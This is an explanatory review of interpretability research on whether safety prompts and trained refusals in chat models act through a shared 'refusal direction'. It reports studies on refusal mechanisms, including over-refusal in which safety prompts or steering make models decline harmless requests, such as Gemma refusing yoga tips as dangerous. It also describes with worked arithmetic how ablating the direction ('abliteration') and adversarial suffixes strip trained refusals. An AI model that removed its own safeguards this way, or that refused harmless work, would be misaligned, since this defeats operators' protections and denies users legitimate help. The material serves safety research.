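# Do safety prompts and trained refusals act through the same refusal direction?

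## Trained refusals, safety prompts and the refusal direction

Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and turn down some requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked one of them, Meta's Llama-3 8B, for a defamatory article claiming that a U.S. president is addicted to heroin. The model declined. Nothing in the conversation told it to refuse, so the refusal came from training alone. Suppose a newspaper runs the same model on its website and forbids any claim about a politician's health in the system prompt, the text that an operator places before each conversation. If the model declines the same request again, the reply doesn't show whether its training or the system prompt caused the refusal.

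A trained refusal is one the model gives because of its training, without a rule in the context that requires it. A safety prompt is text in the context, usually in the system prompt, that tells the model to avoid or decline certain things. A prompt rule is a single prohibition in that text, whether or not it concerns harm. The question is whether trained refusals and safety prompts work through the same mechanism inside the model. Interpretability researchers have found a candidate mechanism, a "refusal direction" whose removal largely stops trained refusals. If safety prompts depend on it too, an operator who relies on both layers has less protection than two layers seem to offer, because one fault could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

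Safety prompts reduce compliance with harmful requests where training has left gaps. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, asked eight open chat models 100 harmful how-to questions, with and without a safety prompt. Llama-2-chat, which had gone through heavy safety training, complied with none of them even without a prompt. Orca-2 complied with 54% without a prompt, but with only 2% when given Llama-2's official safety prompt, a short text telling the model, among other things, that its answers should contain nothing harmful, unethical or illegal. The same prompt also increased over-refusal, the refusal of harmless questions, in Llama-2-chat, which refused 4% of a matching harmless set without the prompt and 21% with it.

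### Activations and the residual stream

To compare how safety prompts and trained refusals work inside a model, we can look at the model's activations. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers updates that vector until the model can predict the next token. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this vector has 1,536 numbers in a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

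In a transformer, the architecture behind most current chat models, each layer adds to a token's activation rather than replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as a sum in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The activation at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the components of earlier layers have written. This running total is called the residual stream. Each layer has two kinds of component that read from it and write back to it. Attention carries information from one token to another, and the multi-layer perceptron mostly transforms what is already there.

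*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes one such stream for every token position. In the newspaper example, the operator's rule fills the earliest positions, followed by the user's request and a few formatting tokens that close the user's turn before the reply begins. Attention in these models lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the streams at the closing tokens can contain information from both the rule and the request. Arditi and colleagues concentrated on this region because the model is forming its response there. The contributions of a safety prompt and of training to a refusal can therefore both appear in the same list of numbers.

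### Estimating, adding and removing a direction

A direction is a fixed set of proportions among all the numbers in the list. To estimate one related to refusal, researchers commonly take a difference in means. They average a model's activations on harmful requests, average its activations on harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first to get a vector, r.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, with an average of (4, 1, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (3, 0, 4), which has length √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5. Dividing r by its length gives r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. The middle number is 0 because the two averages are equal there.

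The projection r̂ᵀx measures how far an activation x extends along this direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries in r̂ and x. For a harmful request with the activation (5, 2, 5), the projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. For a harmless request with the activation (1, 2, 1), it is 1.4.

Activation addition pushes an activation along the direction:

x′ = x + r

The harmless request's vector changes from (1, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 5), and its projection rises from 1.4 to 6.4, which is also the average for harmful requests. Every later layer now receives a harmless request that resembles a harmful one along this direction.

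Directional ablation does the opposite and sets the projection to zero:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

For the harmful request, r̂ᵀx is 7, and 7 times r̂ is (4.2, 0, 5.6). Subtracting that from (5, 2, 5) leaves (0.8, 2, −0.6), whose projection onto r̂ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Ablation removes the activation's component along r̂ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged, including the middle number, 2. Editing the model's weights can produce the same change, a method popularly called abliteration.

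Ablation can help test whether safety prompts and trained refusals share machinery, much as a lesion study in neuroscience disables one structure to see which abilities are lost. Ablating a direction tests whether a behaviour needs it, and adding the direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers say that a direction mediates a behaviour when ablating it removes the behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour.

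### One direction in thirteen models

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a blog post the same team published before the paper, describes how they first looked for a refusal circuit, a set of individual neurons and attention heads that together produce the behaviour. They found its rough outlines but learned little from them. They then tried the coarser hypothesis that one direction might govern refusal. Requests about bombs, blackmail and phishing might all lead to one intermediate signal, something like "should refuse", which later layers turn into an apology. If refusal depends on that one signal, erasing it should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal.

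Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. For each model, they estimated a direction by difference in means and then gave it 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories such as malware, fraud and harassment. They scored every answer twice. The refusal score counts answers that contain a stock phrase like "I cannot" or "As an AI", and the safety score counts those that Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, classifies as safe.

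For Llama-3 8B, ablation reduced the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Refusal rates also dropped in the other models. The gap between 0.01 and 0.15 comes from answers that are neither refusals nor harmful. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B explained that there is none. Conversely, an ablated Qwen 72B opened with a stock refusal phrase but then outlined what the user had asked for. Many later studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Because of cases like these, it does not equal one minus the refusal rate.

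An intervention could also stop refusals by damaging the model's general abilities, so the team checked for that. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3 8B scored 65.8 before ablation and 65.0 after it. Most models' scores on most other benchmarks also barely changed. The consistent exception was TruthfulQA, where Llama-3 8B fell from 51.7 to 48.3. That benchmark includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. The ablated Llama-3 8B still repeated the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when a user asked it to, so ablation doesn't simply block the words used in refusals.

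When given five requests and asked which it should reject, the ablated model picked the same three as the original, though its reasons no longer made sense. It could still identify which requests called for refusal. It is unclear whether an ablated model could also follow a prohibition stated in its context, and results from Arditi and colleagues' own trials with system prompts differed widely between model families.

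Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests, as the hypothesis predicted. The team added it while the models processed 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks that chat models rarely refuse. Gemma 7B refused to give three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. It also rejected a request for a list of present continuous verbs as illegal and unethical.

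### What the direction stands for

The yoga answer is a hint of a problem that Arditi and colleagues acknowledged. The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but they wrote that its meaning remains unclear, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name. The uncertainty comes from how they estimated it. The models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, so the difference in means between the two sets cannot separate harmful content from refusal.

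Evidence from base models strengthens the doubt. A base model is a language model before its developer has trained it to converse, and by default it does not refuse anything. Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models. Harmful text aligned strongly with the direction in the base models and harmless text did not, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety training makes use of a representation that already exists in the base model. If that is right, the direction carried information about content before it had any link to refusal.

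Other researchers changed the contrast to remove the overlap. *ALTSTEER* (2026) compares harmful prompts that a model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, so both sides contain harmful content. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also sorts prompts by whether the model refused them. According to the literature summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the request and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. They reportedly found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

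A safety prompt that warns against dangerous content could work by making the model represent requests as more dangerous. A rule against discussing a competitor's products can't work this way, because those requests aren't dangerous. If the vector that Arditi and colleagues removed mainly represents harm, removing it should weaken the warning more than the competitor rule. If it represents the decision to decline, whatever the reason, removing it should weaken both.

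### Three meanings of "the same direction"

The claim that trained refusals and safety prompts act through the same direction can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The claim that safety prompts and trained refusals act through the same direction may be a claim about similar behaviour: both make a model refuse more often, with similar wording and similar errors. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) studies behaviour. It uses signal detection theory from psychology to measure separately how well a model tells safe requests from unsafe ones and how readily it refuses. Changes to the system prompt had larger and more consistent effects on readiness to refuse than on the ability to tell requests apart. This somewhat resembles activation addition, which also produces refusals regardless of whether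 a request deserves one. But quite different changes inside a model can produce the same refusal, so a study of outputs cannot distinguish them.

A claim about geometric alignment is more specific: it says that the shift a safety prompt causes in the model's activations points the same way as the refusal direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In the running example, if a safety prompt shifts a request's activation by (3, 4, 0), the shift has length 5, as r does, and its cosine with r = (3, 0, 4) is 9/25, or 0.36. Two random vectors in three dimensions would have a cosine above 0.36 or below −0.36 more often than not. Real activations have many more dimensions. For activations of 2,048 numbers, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the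 cosine expected by chance as about 0.02, so 0.36 would suggest a real relationship, although the two directions would still be far from identical.

The answer depends heavily on which vector is called the refusal direction. The same paper compares six estimates of it in a single model, with refusals that include declining questions about events after the model's training data ends. Estimates from the model's activations had cosines of 0.33 to 0.59 with one another, but only 0.09 to 0.27 with estimates on the output side. One estimate came from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise refusals from activations. It separated refusals from other answers as well as any other estimate did, but had the least effect on the model's behaviour. The founding papers here also used different methods. Zheng and colleagues fitted a classifier to refusal rates and used the direction in which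 predicted refusal rises, whereas Arditi and colleagues used a difference in means, selected for its effect under intervention. Zheng and colleagues' finding that safety prompts move requests in a "higher-refusal" direction therefore does not show movement along the vector that Arditi and colleagues ablated.

Directions can also differ and still affect behaviour similarly. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for 11 sets of requests that call for some kind of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The types of refusal did respond differently to ablation. Removing the direction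 for safety refusals made those refusals collapse, while refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. So if adding a safety-prompt direction had the same effect as adding the refusal direction, that would be only weak evidence that safety prompts and trained refusals share a pathway.

Shared causal mediation matters most for the risk of common-cause failure. It means that refusals caused by a prompt fail when someone removes the direction that trained refusals need. A cosine can't show whether this happens. In the example, ablating r̂ removes only the part of the safety prompt's shift that lies along r̂, which has length 1.8, and leaves (1.92, 4, −1.44), which has length about 4.7. Whether the model still refuses depends on how later layers use the remainder. They might ignore it entirely, or it might be enough to produce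 a refusal.

Experiments show that the angle between two directions can mislead about whether they act independently. Wollschläger and colleagues constructed a direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, because the network's nonlinear steps couple them. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which two directions are representationally independent when ablating one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that a direction for a compliant persona suppresses refusal in a Llama and a Qwen model, although its cosines with the refusal direction are only −0.18 and −0.28, too far from −1 for simple cancellation to explain the effect.

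They then found several directions that approximately meet that standard and can each influence refusal, so "a single direction" in Arditi and colleagues' title seems too strong. Arditi and colleagues described their own result as an existence proof. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only representation of it, or a complete one. A safety prompt could therefore act through a representation that trained refusals use and also through one that they don't.

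To test whether the same direction mediates both kinds of refusal, the informative requests are those that the model answers without the safety prompt and declines with it. If the model would decline a request anyway, ablating the direction with the prompt in place mostly measures the trained refusal again. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a test, although its prompt lowers refusal. The study examined how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, since some models refuse to engage with them. The researchers derived a direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about self-harm, and compared its effects with those of random directions of matched size. Their analyses suggest that the same direction may mediate these refusals and refusals of harmful requests.

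Goel and colleagues studied a clinician-written protocol that made the models engage more. They measured how far the protocol lowered the projection on the refusal direction, then subtracted that amount when the protocol was absent and added it back when it was present. If the protocol works by lowering the projection, the subtraction should imitate its effect and the addition should cancel it. For a safety prompt the signs would be reversed, since a prompt that acts through this direction should raise the projection. The design also allows for partial mediation, in which undoing the shift removes only some of the prompt's effect.

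## The case that both act through one pathway

The simplest answer is that safety training and safety prompts affect a model's activations in the same way. Arditi and colleagues found that one direction mediates trained refusals, and Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts move activations toward refusal. If that movement is along the same direction, a safety prompt strengthens the signal that trained refusals already use, and removing the direction should disable both safeguards.

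This conclusion is an inference from separate papers, and neither team tested it. Arditi and colleagues wanted to know how trained refusals work, while Zheng and colleagues wanted to write better safety prompts. Arditi and colleagues cite the earlier paper only in a list of studies on how models represent particular features, under harmlessness. The inference assumes that both teams found the same direction, although they estimated it differently, and that the movement along it is what makes a prompted model refuse.

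These assumptions seem plausible. Safety training appears to have attached refusal to a representation that base models already had. A prompt that warns against harmful, unethical or illegal content could easily draw on the same representation, since it is about the same subject.

Text in the context can also affect refusal through this direction. Adversarial suffixes are strings of mostly meaningless text that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make the model comply. Arditi and colleagues found that these suffixes suppress the spread of the refusal direction across token positions. A safety prompt is also text in the model's context, so it might raise refusal by strengthening the signal along the same direction.

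Goel and colleagues tested a clinician-written protocol, which is closer to a real system prompt. It lowered both refusals and the projection on the refusal direction in the two models that had refused most. Reversing the drop in projection restored some refusals in Phi-4-mini but none in Llama-3.1-8B, so the result only partly supports a single pathway, even for a prompt that lowers refusal.

*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) offers a weaker hint. Its method selects a refusal direction by comparing activations, without using the model's output. It still found a usable direction when a system prompt had made the model refuse everything, which suggests that prompted refusal doesn't hide or replace the usual representation. But Siu and colleagues removed the prompt before evaluating the direction, so their result doesn't show whether ablating it would have stopped the prompted refusals.

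The argument does not require a single refusal direction, and Joad and colleagues, among others, dispute that there is only one. The risk would be the same if both kinds of refusal depended on the same small set of directions.

### Better recognition or a lower threshold

Zheng and colleagues considered two possible reasons why models comply with harmful questions. The models may be unable to tell harmful questions from harmless ones, in which case safety prompts might help them do so. Or the models may recognise the harm but not refuse, in which case safety prompts might make refusal more likely. This second effect would also lead to more refusals of harmless questions.

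To separate these possibilities, the researchers needed harmful and harmless questions that differed in little except harm. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "how to" questions that shared a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They discarded pairs in which GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question, checked the rest by hand, and matched the two sets for length. This left 100 harmful questions averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8.

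They put these questions to eight open chat models with 7 billion parameters each. They asked every question without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts: Llama-2's official prompt, a shortened version of it, and one adapted from Mistral's official prompt. Each model answered every version 20 times, with some randomness in word choice. For harmful questions, they counted an answer as compliance if LlamaGuard, a separate safety classifier, labeled it unsafe. For harmless questions, they searched the answers for stock refusal phrases.

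The table gives their results without a prompt and with Llama-2's official one.

| Model | Harmful questions complied with: no prompt → prompt | Harmless questions refused: no prompt → prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0% → 0% | 4% → 21% |
| CodeLlama-instruct | 4% → 1% | 6% → 20% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% |
| Orca-2 | 54% → 2% | 0% → 4% |
| Mistral-instruct v0.1 | 65% → 20% | 0% → 5% |
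| Mistral-instruct v0.2 | 27% → 0% | 0% → 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% → 12% | 0% → 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5-1210 | 58% → 3% | 0% → 1% |

These percentages are shares of questions, and judging by the answer counts in the paper's appendix, a question counted if even one of its 20 answers was compliant. Orca-2's 54% corresponds to 330 of 2,000 answers, or 16.5%, and the prompt reduced that to 2 answers. Llama-2-chat's refusals of harmless questions roughly doubled, from 54 to 112 of 2,000 answers, a smaller relative increase than the rise from 4% to 21% of questions.

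Over-refusal rose in all eight models, as we would expect if the prompt lowered the threshold for refusal. It rose most in Llama-2-chat and CodeLlama, the two with extensive safety training. They already refused nearly every harmful question, so the prompt's main visible effect was to make them refuse harmless questions near the threshold. In the less heavily trained models, the prompt mostly stopped harmful answers.

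### What the activations showed

Zheng and colleagues could not tell from behaviour alone why the prompts worked, so they examined the models' activations. They took the last input token's vector at the top layer, which the model uses to predict the first word of its answer. They collected 800 vectors per model, one for each of the 200 questions under each of the four prompt conditions.

They looked for patterns in these vectors, each thousands of numbers long, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions gave a flat map with one point for each combination of question and prompt condition. The map captures about 55% of the variation in Llama-2-chat but only about 23% in CodeLlama.

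Without a safety prompt, a straight line already separated most of the harmful questions on the map from the harmless ones. The team fitted that line by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label from numbers. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably widen the separation, either on the map or along the third to sixth components, where the two kinds of question were hard to tell apart with or without a prompt. If the models had complied because they could not recognise harm, the two kinds should have overlapped on the map without a safety prompt and moved apart with one. The team therefore rejected the idea that safety prompts work by improving recognition.

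That seems right for questions this plain, but it may not hold for harder ones. Zheng and colleagues note that their questions are unambiguously harmful or harmless, so the models had little room to improve at telling them apart. Requests with a disguised purpose would leave more room. The separation on the map also shows only that the activations contain information about harm, and that information may not affect how the model answers.

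They then ignored the harm labels and labeled each point with the share of the question's 20 answers that were refusals. A second logistic regression separated questions that the model tended to refuse from those it tended to answer. They define the refusal direction as the vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the refused side. All three safety prompts moved questions in similar directions, usually with a component along the refusal direction. The effect was clearest for harmful questions, but harmless ones moved as well.

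This evidence is partly circular. The team fitted the arrow to prompted and unprompted questions together, and the prompted ones had higher refusal rates, so an arrow pointing from low to high refusal will tend to point the way the prompts moved the questions. Having "a component" along the arrow is also a weak condition, because two arrows on a flat map are almost never exactly at right angles. The similarity between the three prompts' movements is better evidence, since nothing in the method forced them to agree. The best evidence comes from what happened when the team pushed along the arrow.

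### Tuning a prompt along the direction

Zheng and colleagues used their finding to develop Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), a method for improving safety prompts. DRO changes only the prompt, not the model's weights. A model first converts each token into an embedding, the vector that enters the residual stream. DRO starts with the embeddings of a human-written safety prompt and adjusts them directly, so the result need not correspond to actual words.

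The method first builds a small map of the model's activations. It takes the 800 vectors described above and reduces each vector x to its first four principal components:

g(x) = Vᵀ(x − a)

Here a is the centre of the points and V contains the four directions. A logistic regression on refusal rates then gives every activation a refusal score:

f(x) = wᵀg(x) + b

The vector w is the refusal direction on this map, and a higher score means that the model is more likely to refuse.

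Next, the method compares each question's score under the adjusted prompt with its score under the original one. Call the difference Δ. It measures how far the adjustment has moved the question along the refusal direction. Training then minimises a penalty:

- for a harmful question, −log σ(Δ)
- for a harmless question, −log(1 − σ(Δ))

The function σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before any adjustment, Δ is 0 and the penalty is 0.69 for both kinds of question. If the adjustment raises a question's score by 2, the penalty falls to 0.13 when the question is harmful and rises to 2.13 when it is harmless. The penalty is therefore lowest for a prompt that pushes harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it.

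DRO adds two more terms. One has the same form but uses a score for harmfulness instead of refusal, to preserve the model's ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. The other penalises changes to the activation outside the four mapped directions, because that part carries information the model needs to write a good answer. Without this last term, the models' average win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the full method.

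The team trained on the 200 "how to" questions and tested on other collections. On 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used test set, the eight models complied with an average of 49.4% with no safety prompt, 10.3% with Llama-2's official prompt, and 1.4% after DRO had tuned that prompt. Most of the drop from 10.3% to 1.4% came from one model, Mistral-instruct v0.1, which went from 62% to 6%. Six of the other seven already complied with 4% or less before tuning. On a second set, MaliciousInstruct, the average fell from 9.8% to 1.6%, and more of the models contributed. Refusals of new harmless questions also fell, from 7.1% to 2.0%.

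Training the prompt to move questions along the refusal direction accounted for almost all of the drop in compliance, which bears on the choice between recognition and threshold. When the team removed the refusal term and kept the harmfulness term, which trains the prompt to make harmful and harmless questions look more different, average compliance on AdvBench was 10.0%, hardly better than with the original prompt. When they removed the harmfulness term and kept the refusal term, it was 0.5%.

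An ordinary safety prompt moves the activations for harmful and harmless questions in the same direction, and over-refusal rises. DRO could learn from 200 examples to move them in opposite directions because the activations already distinguished the two kinds of question.

This is stronger evidence than the map, because the team set out to move activations along a direction and the models' refusals changed as intended on unfamiliar requests. It doesn't show that human-written prompts work the same way, since a tuned prompt might act through a mechanism that ordinary text seldom triggers. This is less likely because when the team looked up the word nearest to each tuned embedding, they got back almost exactly the original prompts, with slight differences in only 6 of 24 cases. DRO seems to have strengthened an effect that the original wording already had.

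Results with adversarial suffixes are also consistent with a single pathway. Zheng and colleagues attached suffixes from an automated attack called GCG to the AdvBench instructions. Without a safety prompt, this raised average compliance to 54.1%. Llama-2's official prompt cut compliance to 13.3%, and the tuned version cut it to 3.1%. If suffixes lower a refusal signal, as Arditi and colleagues found in separate experiments, a prompt that raises the same signal would counteract them. But nobody measured both effects along one direction in one model, and a prompt that worked in some other way could also have resisted the attack.

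### Measuring the threshold in behaviour

Zheng and colleagues' models are old and small by current standards. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the distinction between recognition and threshold on newer models, using only their outputs. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families. Each family had a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, and came in vague and explicit versions, plus a version that added instructions for doubtful cases. They tested 13 models with these prompts, keeping the requests fixed.

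Their signal detection analysis starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. From these come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The first, d′, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A model that refused both equally often would score 0. The second, c, is the threshold for refusing, and a model with a lower c refuses more readily. A prompt that improved the model's discrimination would raise d′, while one that only made it more cautious would lower c and leave d′ unchanged.

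Gupta and Tanwisuth report effects as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors. The prompt family had a value of .286 for the threshold, c, and .080 for discrimination, d′. On average, c was .553 with prompts that prioritised answering and .302 with prompts that prioritised refusing, and it was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models.

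Suppose a model has a d′ of 2.4, close to the averages in the study. Rearranging the two formulas gives:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(FA) = −d′/2 − c

With an answering prompt, c is .553, so z(H) is 0.647 and z(FA) is −1.753. The model refuses about 74% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. With a refusing prompt, c falls to .302, so z(H) is 0.898 and z(FA) is −1.502. The model then refuses about 82% of harmful requests, but also about 7% of harmless ones. d′ would have to rise to about 2.65 for the model to refuse 82% of harmful requests and still only 4% of harmless ones. Changing the prompt family did not reliably raise d′.

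Clearer instructions also changed c but left discrimination almost level. As prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback rule, c fell from .506 to .435 to .363. Discrimination was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, and those differences were not statistically significant. A more careful safety prompt may therefore make a model more cautious without making it better at judging which requests deserve caution.

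There is much less evidence for the strongest models in the study. Ten open models answered 850 requests under every prompt, but the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 because of cost. The 28 requests common to all 13 models included only eight unsafe ones, so one changed answer could shift a hit rate by more than 12 percentage points. The overall pattern still held when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted every model to those 28 requests, with partial eta squared of .215 for the threshold and .060 for discrimination.

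Gupta and Tanwisuth count each answer as either a refusal or not, which may also hide some improvement. If a prompt leads a model to decline the dangerous part of a request and offer a safe alternative, that counts as a failure to refuse, although it may be the best response. They also point out that d′ describes refusals and does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm. A model could recognise harm perfectly and still have a low d′ because it rarely acts on that recognition.

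Studies of activations partly address that last gap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals in ordinary conversation with refusals when models have access to tools. The models kept substantial information about harmfulness in both settings, but the threshold at which that information led to refusal was different with tools. Much of the change appeared as soon as the context offered a tool, before anyone told the model to use it. This fits one part of Zheng and colleagues' account, that context can change how readily a model refuses without erasing its recognition of harm.

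### Safety reminders compared with safety training

Zheng and colleagues and Gupta and Tanwisuth both studied what prompts do. To assess the one-pathway argument, it would also help to know whether training has the same effect. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, compared prompts and training directly, mainly in LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images as well as text. The defences they tested included safety reminders in the system prompt, further training on safety examples, and methods that rewrite the user's request before the model answers.

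They showed the model a request, asked it to choose between complying and refusing on ethical and legal grounds, and measured the probability it gave to the option "refuse", without reading activations. To cancel out any preference for one label, they asked twice with the labels swapped and averaged the results. They then checked whether each defence raised the average for all requests or increased the gap between harmful and benign ones.

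Reminders and safety training both raised the probability of refusal for harmful and benign requests, without necessarily widening the gap between the two. Long and colleagues call this effect a safety shift. Rewriting the request tended to widen the gap instead, for example by having the model first state the intention behind a question and then use that statement when answering. The same pattern appeared in three other vision-language models and in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model.

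This is the most direct behavioural evidence for a shared pathway, since it compares the two layers on the same requests with the same measure. But the measure is uncertain, because what a model chooses when asked whether it would refuse a request may differ from what it does when it receives that request. Long and colleagues ranked the defences by how many harmful requests the model refused in each setting, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.59. They also caution that they have not validated the probability as a measure of the model's internal preference.

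They also tested the defences on actual answers. On MM-SafetyBench, a test set that hides the harmful part of a request in an image, the smaller LLaVA model refused 6% of harmful requests without any defence, 12% with one of the reminders, 20% after safety training, and 56% with both the reminder and the training.

Suppose the reminder and the training worked through two mechanisms that never interacted, and the model refused whenever either one led it to. The combination could then catch at most 32% of requests (12% plus 20%), and only if the two never caught the same request. The observed 56% is well above that limit, so the two defences must interact. They would interact if both added to one refusal signal, because a request that neither could push over the threshold alone might cross it with both. The larger LLaVA model also exceeded its limit, but narrowly, with 35% against 31%.

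But the excess has other possible explanations. Safety training might make a model better at following safety reminders, so the two could interact without sharing a refusal signal. The reminder also told the model to answer "I am sorry" to unethical content, and the scoring counted that phrase as a refusal. On a second test set, MOSSBench, the smaller model refused 32% of the time with one defence, 50% with the other and 61% with both. Two independent mechanisms would have produced about 66%, so this result gives no sign of a shared signal.

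### Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour

The main objection to the one-pathway argument is that different changes inside a model can produce the same general increase in refusals. A model might, for example, give every request a refusal score and refuse when the score is above 5. If three requests have scores of 2, 4 and 6, it refuses only the last. A safety prompt might add 2 to every score, giving 4, 6 and 8, so that the model refuses the last two. The prompt might instead lower the threshold to 3, with the same result. Or a separate process might compare each request with the prompt and cause the model to refuse the request with a score of 4 without using the score.

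All three cases would produce the same two refusals and the same values of d′ and c, so a study of outputs could not distinguish them. Ablation could distinguish some of them. Setting every score to zero would end the refusals if the prompt had only lowered the threshold to 3, or if it had raised the score and the ablation erased that contribution too. The refusal that came from the separate process would remain.

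The example also shows why refusals can depend on the refusal direction without a shift along it. A prompt that lowers the threshold doesn't move any activation along the direction, yet removing the direction eliminates the prompt's refusals. An operator would have a single point of failure even though Zheng and colleagues' measurements would have shown no movement toward refusal.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) raises a related problem in tests where users write their requests in code. A coding scheme could damage the model's representation of harm, or it could leave it intact but interfere with its later use. The first problem requires more or better safety training and the second requires fixing how the model uses that representation, but refusal rates look the same in both cases. The researchers tried to distinguish the two cases with a probe of the model's activations, but withdrew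 the attempt because the probe was not reliable enough.

Zheng and colleagues examined their models' internals, so the objection is weaker against their work. But their refusal direction comes from a different layer and method than the one Arditi and colleagues ablated, and Zheng and colleagues did not test whether removing their own direction would make prompted refusals fail.

The safety prompts tested were all about harm, which the models could already recognise without them. A general push toward refusal could not explain how a model follows a newspaper's prompt that forbids claims about politicians' health, because the model has to work out from the prompt which requests the rule covers.

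## The case that prompt rules are followed by a separate pathway

An online shop might run its assistant on an ordinary chat model, with a system prompt that forbids discussing competitors' prices. When a customer asks whether a kettle costs less elsewhere, the assistant replies that it can only help with the shop's own range. The question is harmless, and the same model would have answered it without the rule, so recognition of harm can't explain the refusal.

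As with the newspaper's rule about politicians' health, the model has to work out from the prompt that the rule covers the question, even if the customer asks whether to shop around without mentioning prices. If the operator replaces the rule with one against discussing delivery times, the model should answer the kettle question and decline one about delivery times, so it can't have learned in training which of the two to refuse.

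On the separate-pathway view, models follow the rules in safety prompts through the same mechanism they use for any other instruction, such as "answer in French". A trained refusal instead starts from a representation of harm that training has linked to declining. Removing the refusal direction would then stop trained refusals but leave prompt rules in force, so an operator who relies on both would have two separate safeguards. This view is a reconstruction from studies of how models follow instructions, most of which did not look at refusal.

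### How an instruction reaches the answer

Much of the research on this uses simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, which a user can set with examples (Japan, Tokyo; Chile, Santiago) or state in words. According to the background in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), Hendel and colleagues found in 2023 that activations from different example prompts for one task share a common component. Injecting this "task vector" into a prompt without examples partly restored the behaviour.

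Todd and colleagues (2024) built a similar "function vector" from the outputs of particular attention heads, the units of an attention layer that move information between tokens. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, asked whether written instructions rely on the same heads as examples. They recorded each head's average output at the last token of prompts that the model answered correctly. They then replaced the instruction with uninformative text, restored one head's recorded output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. To form the function vector, they summed the average outputs of the 20 heads that raised it most. Adding this vector to questions without instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

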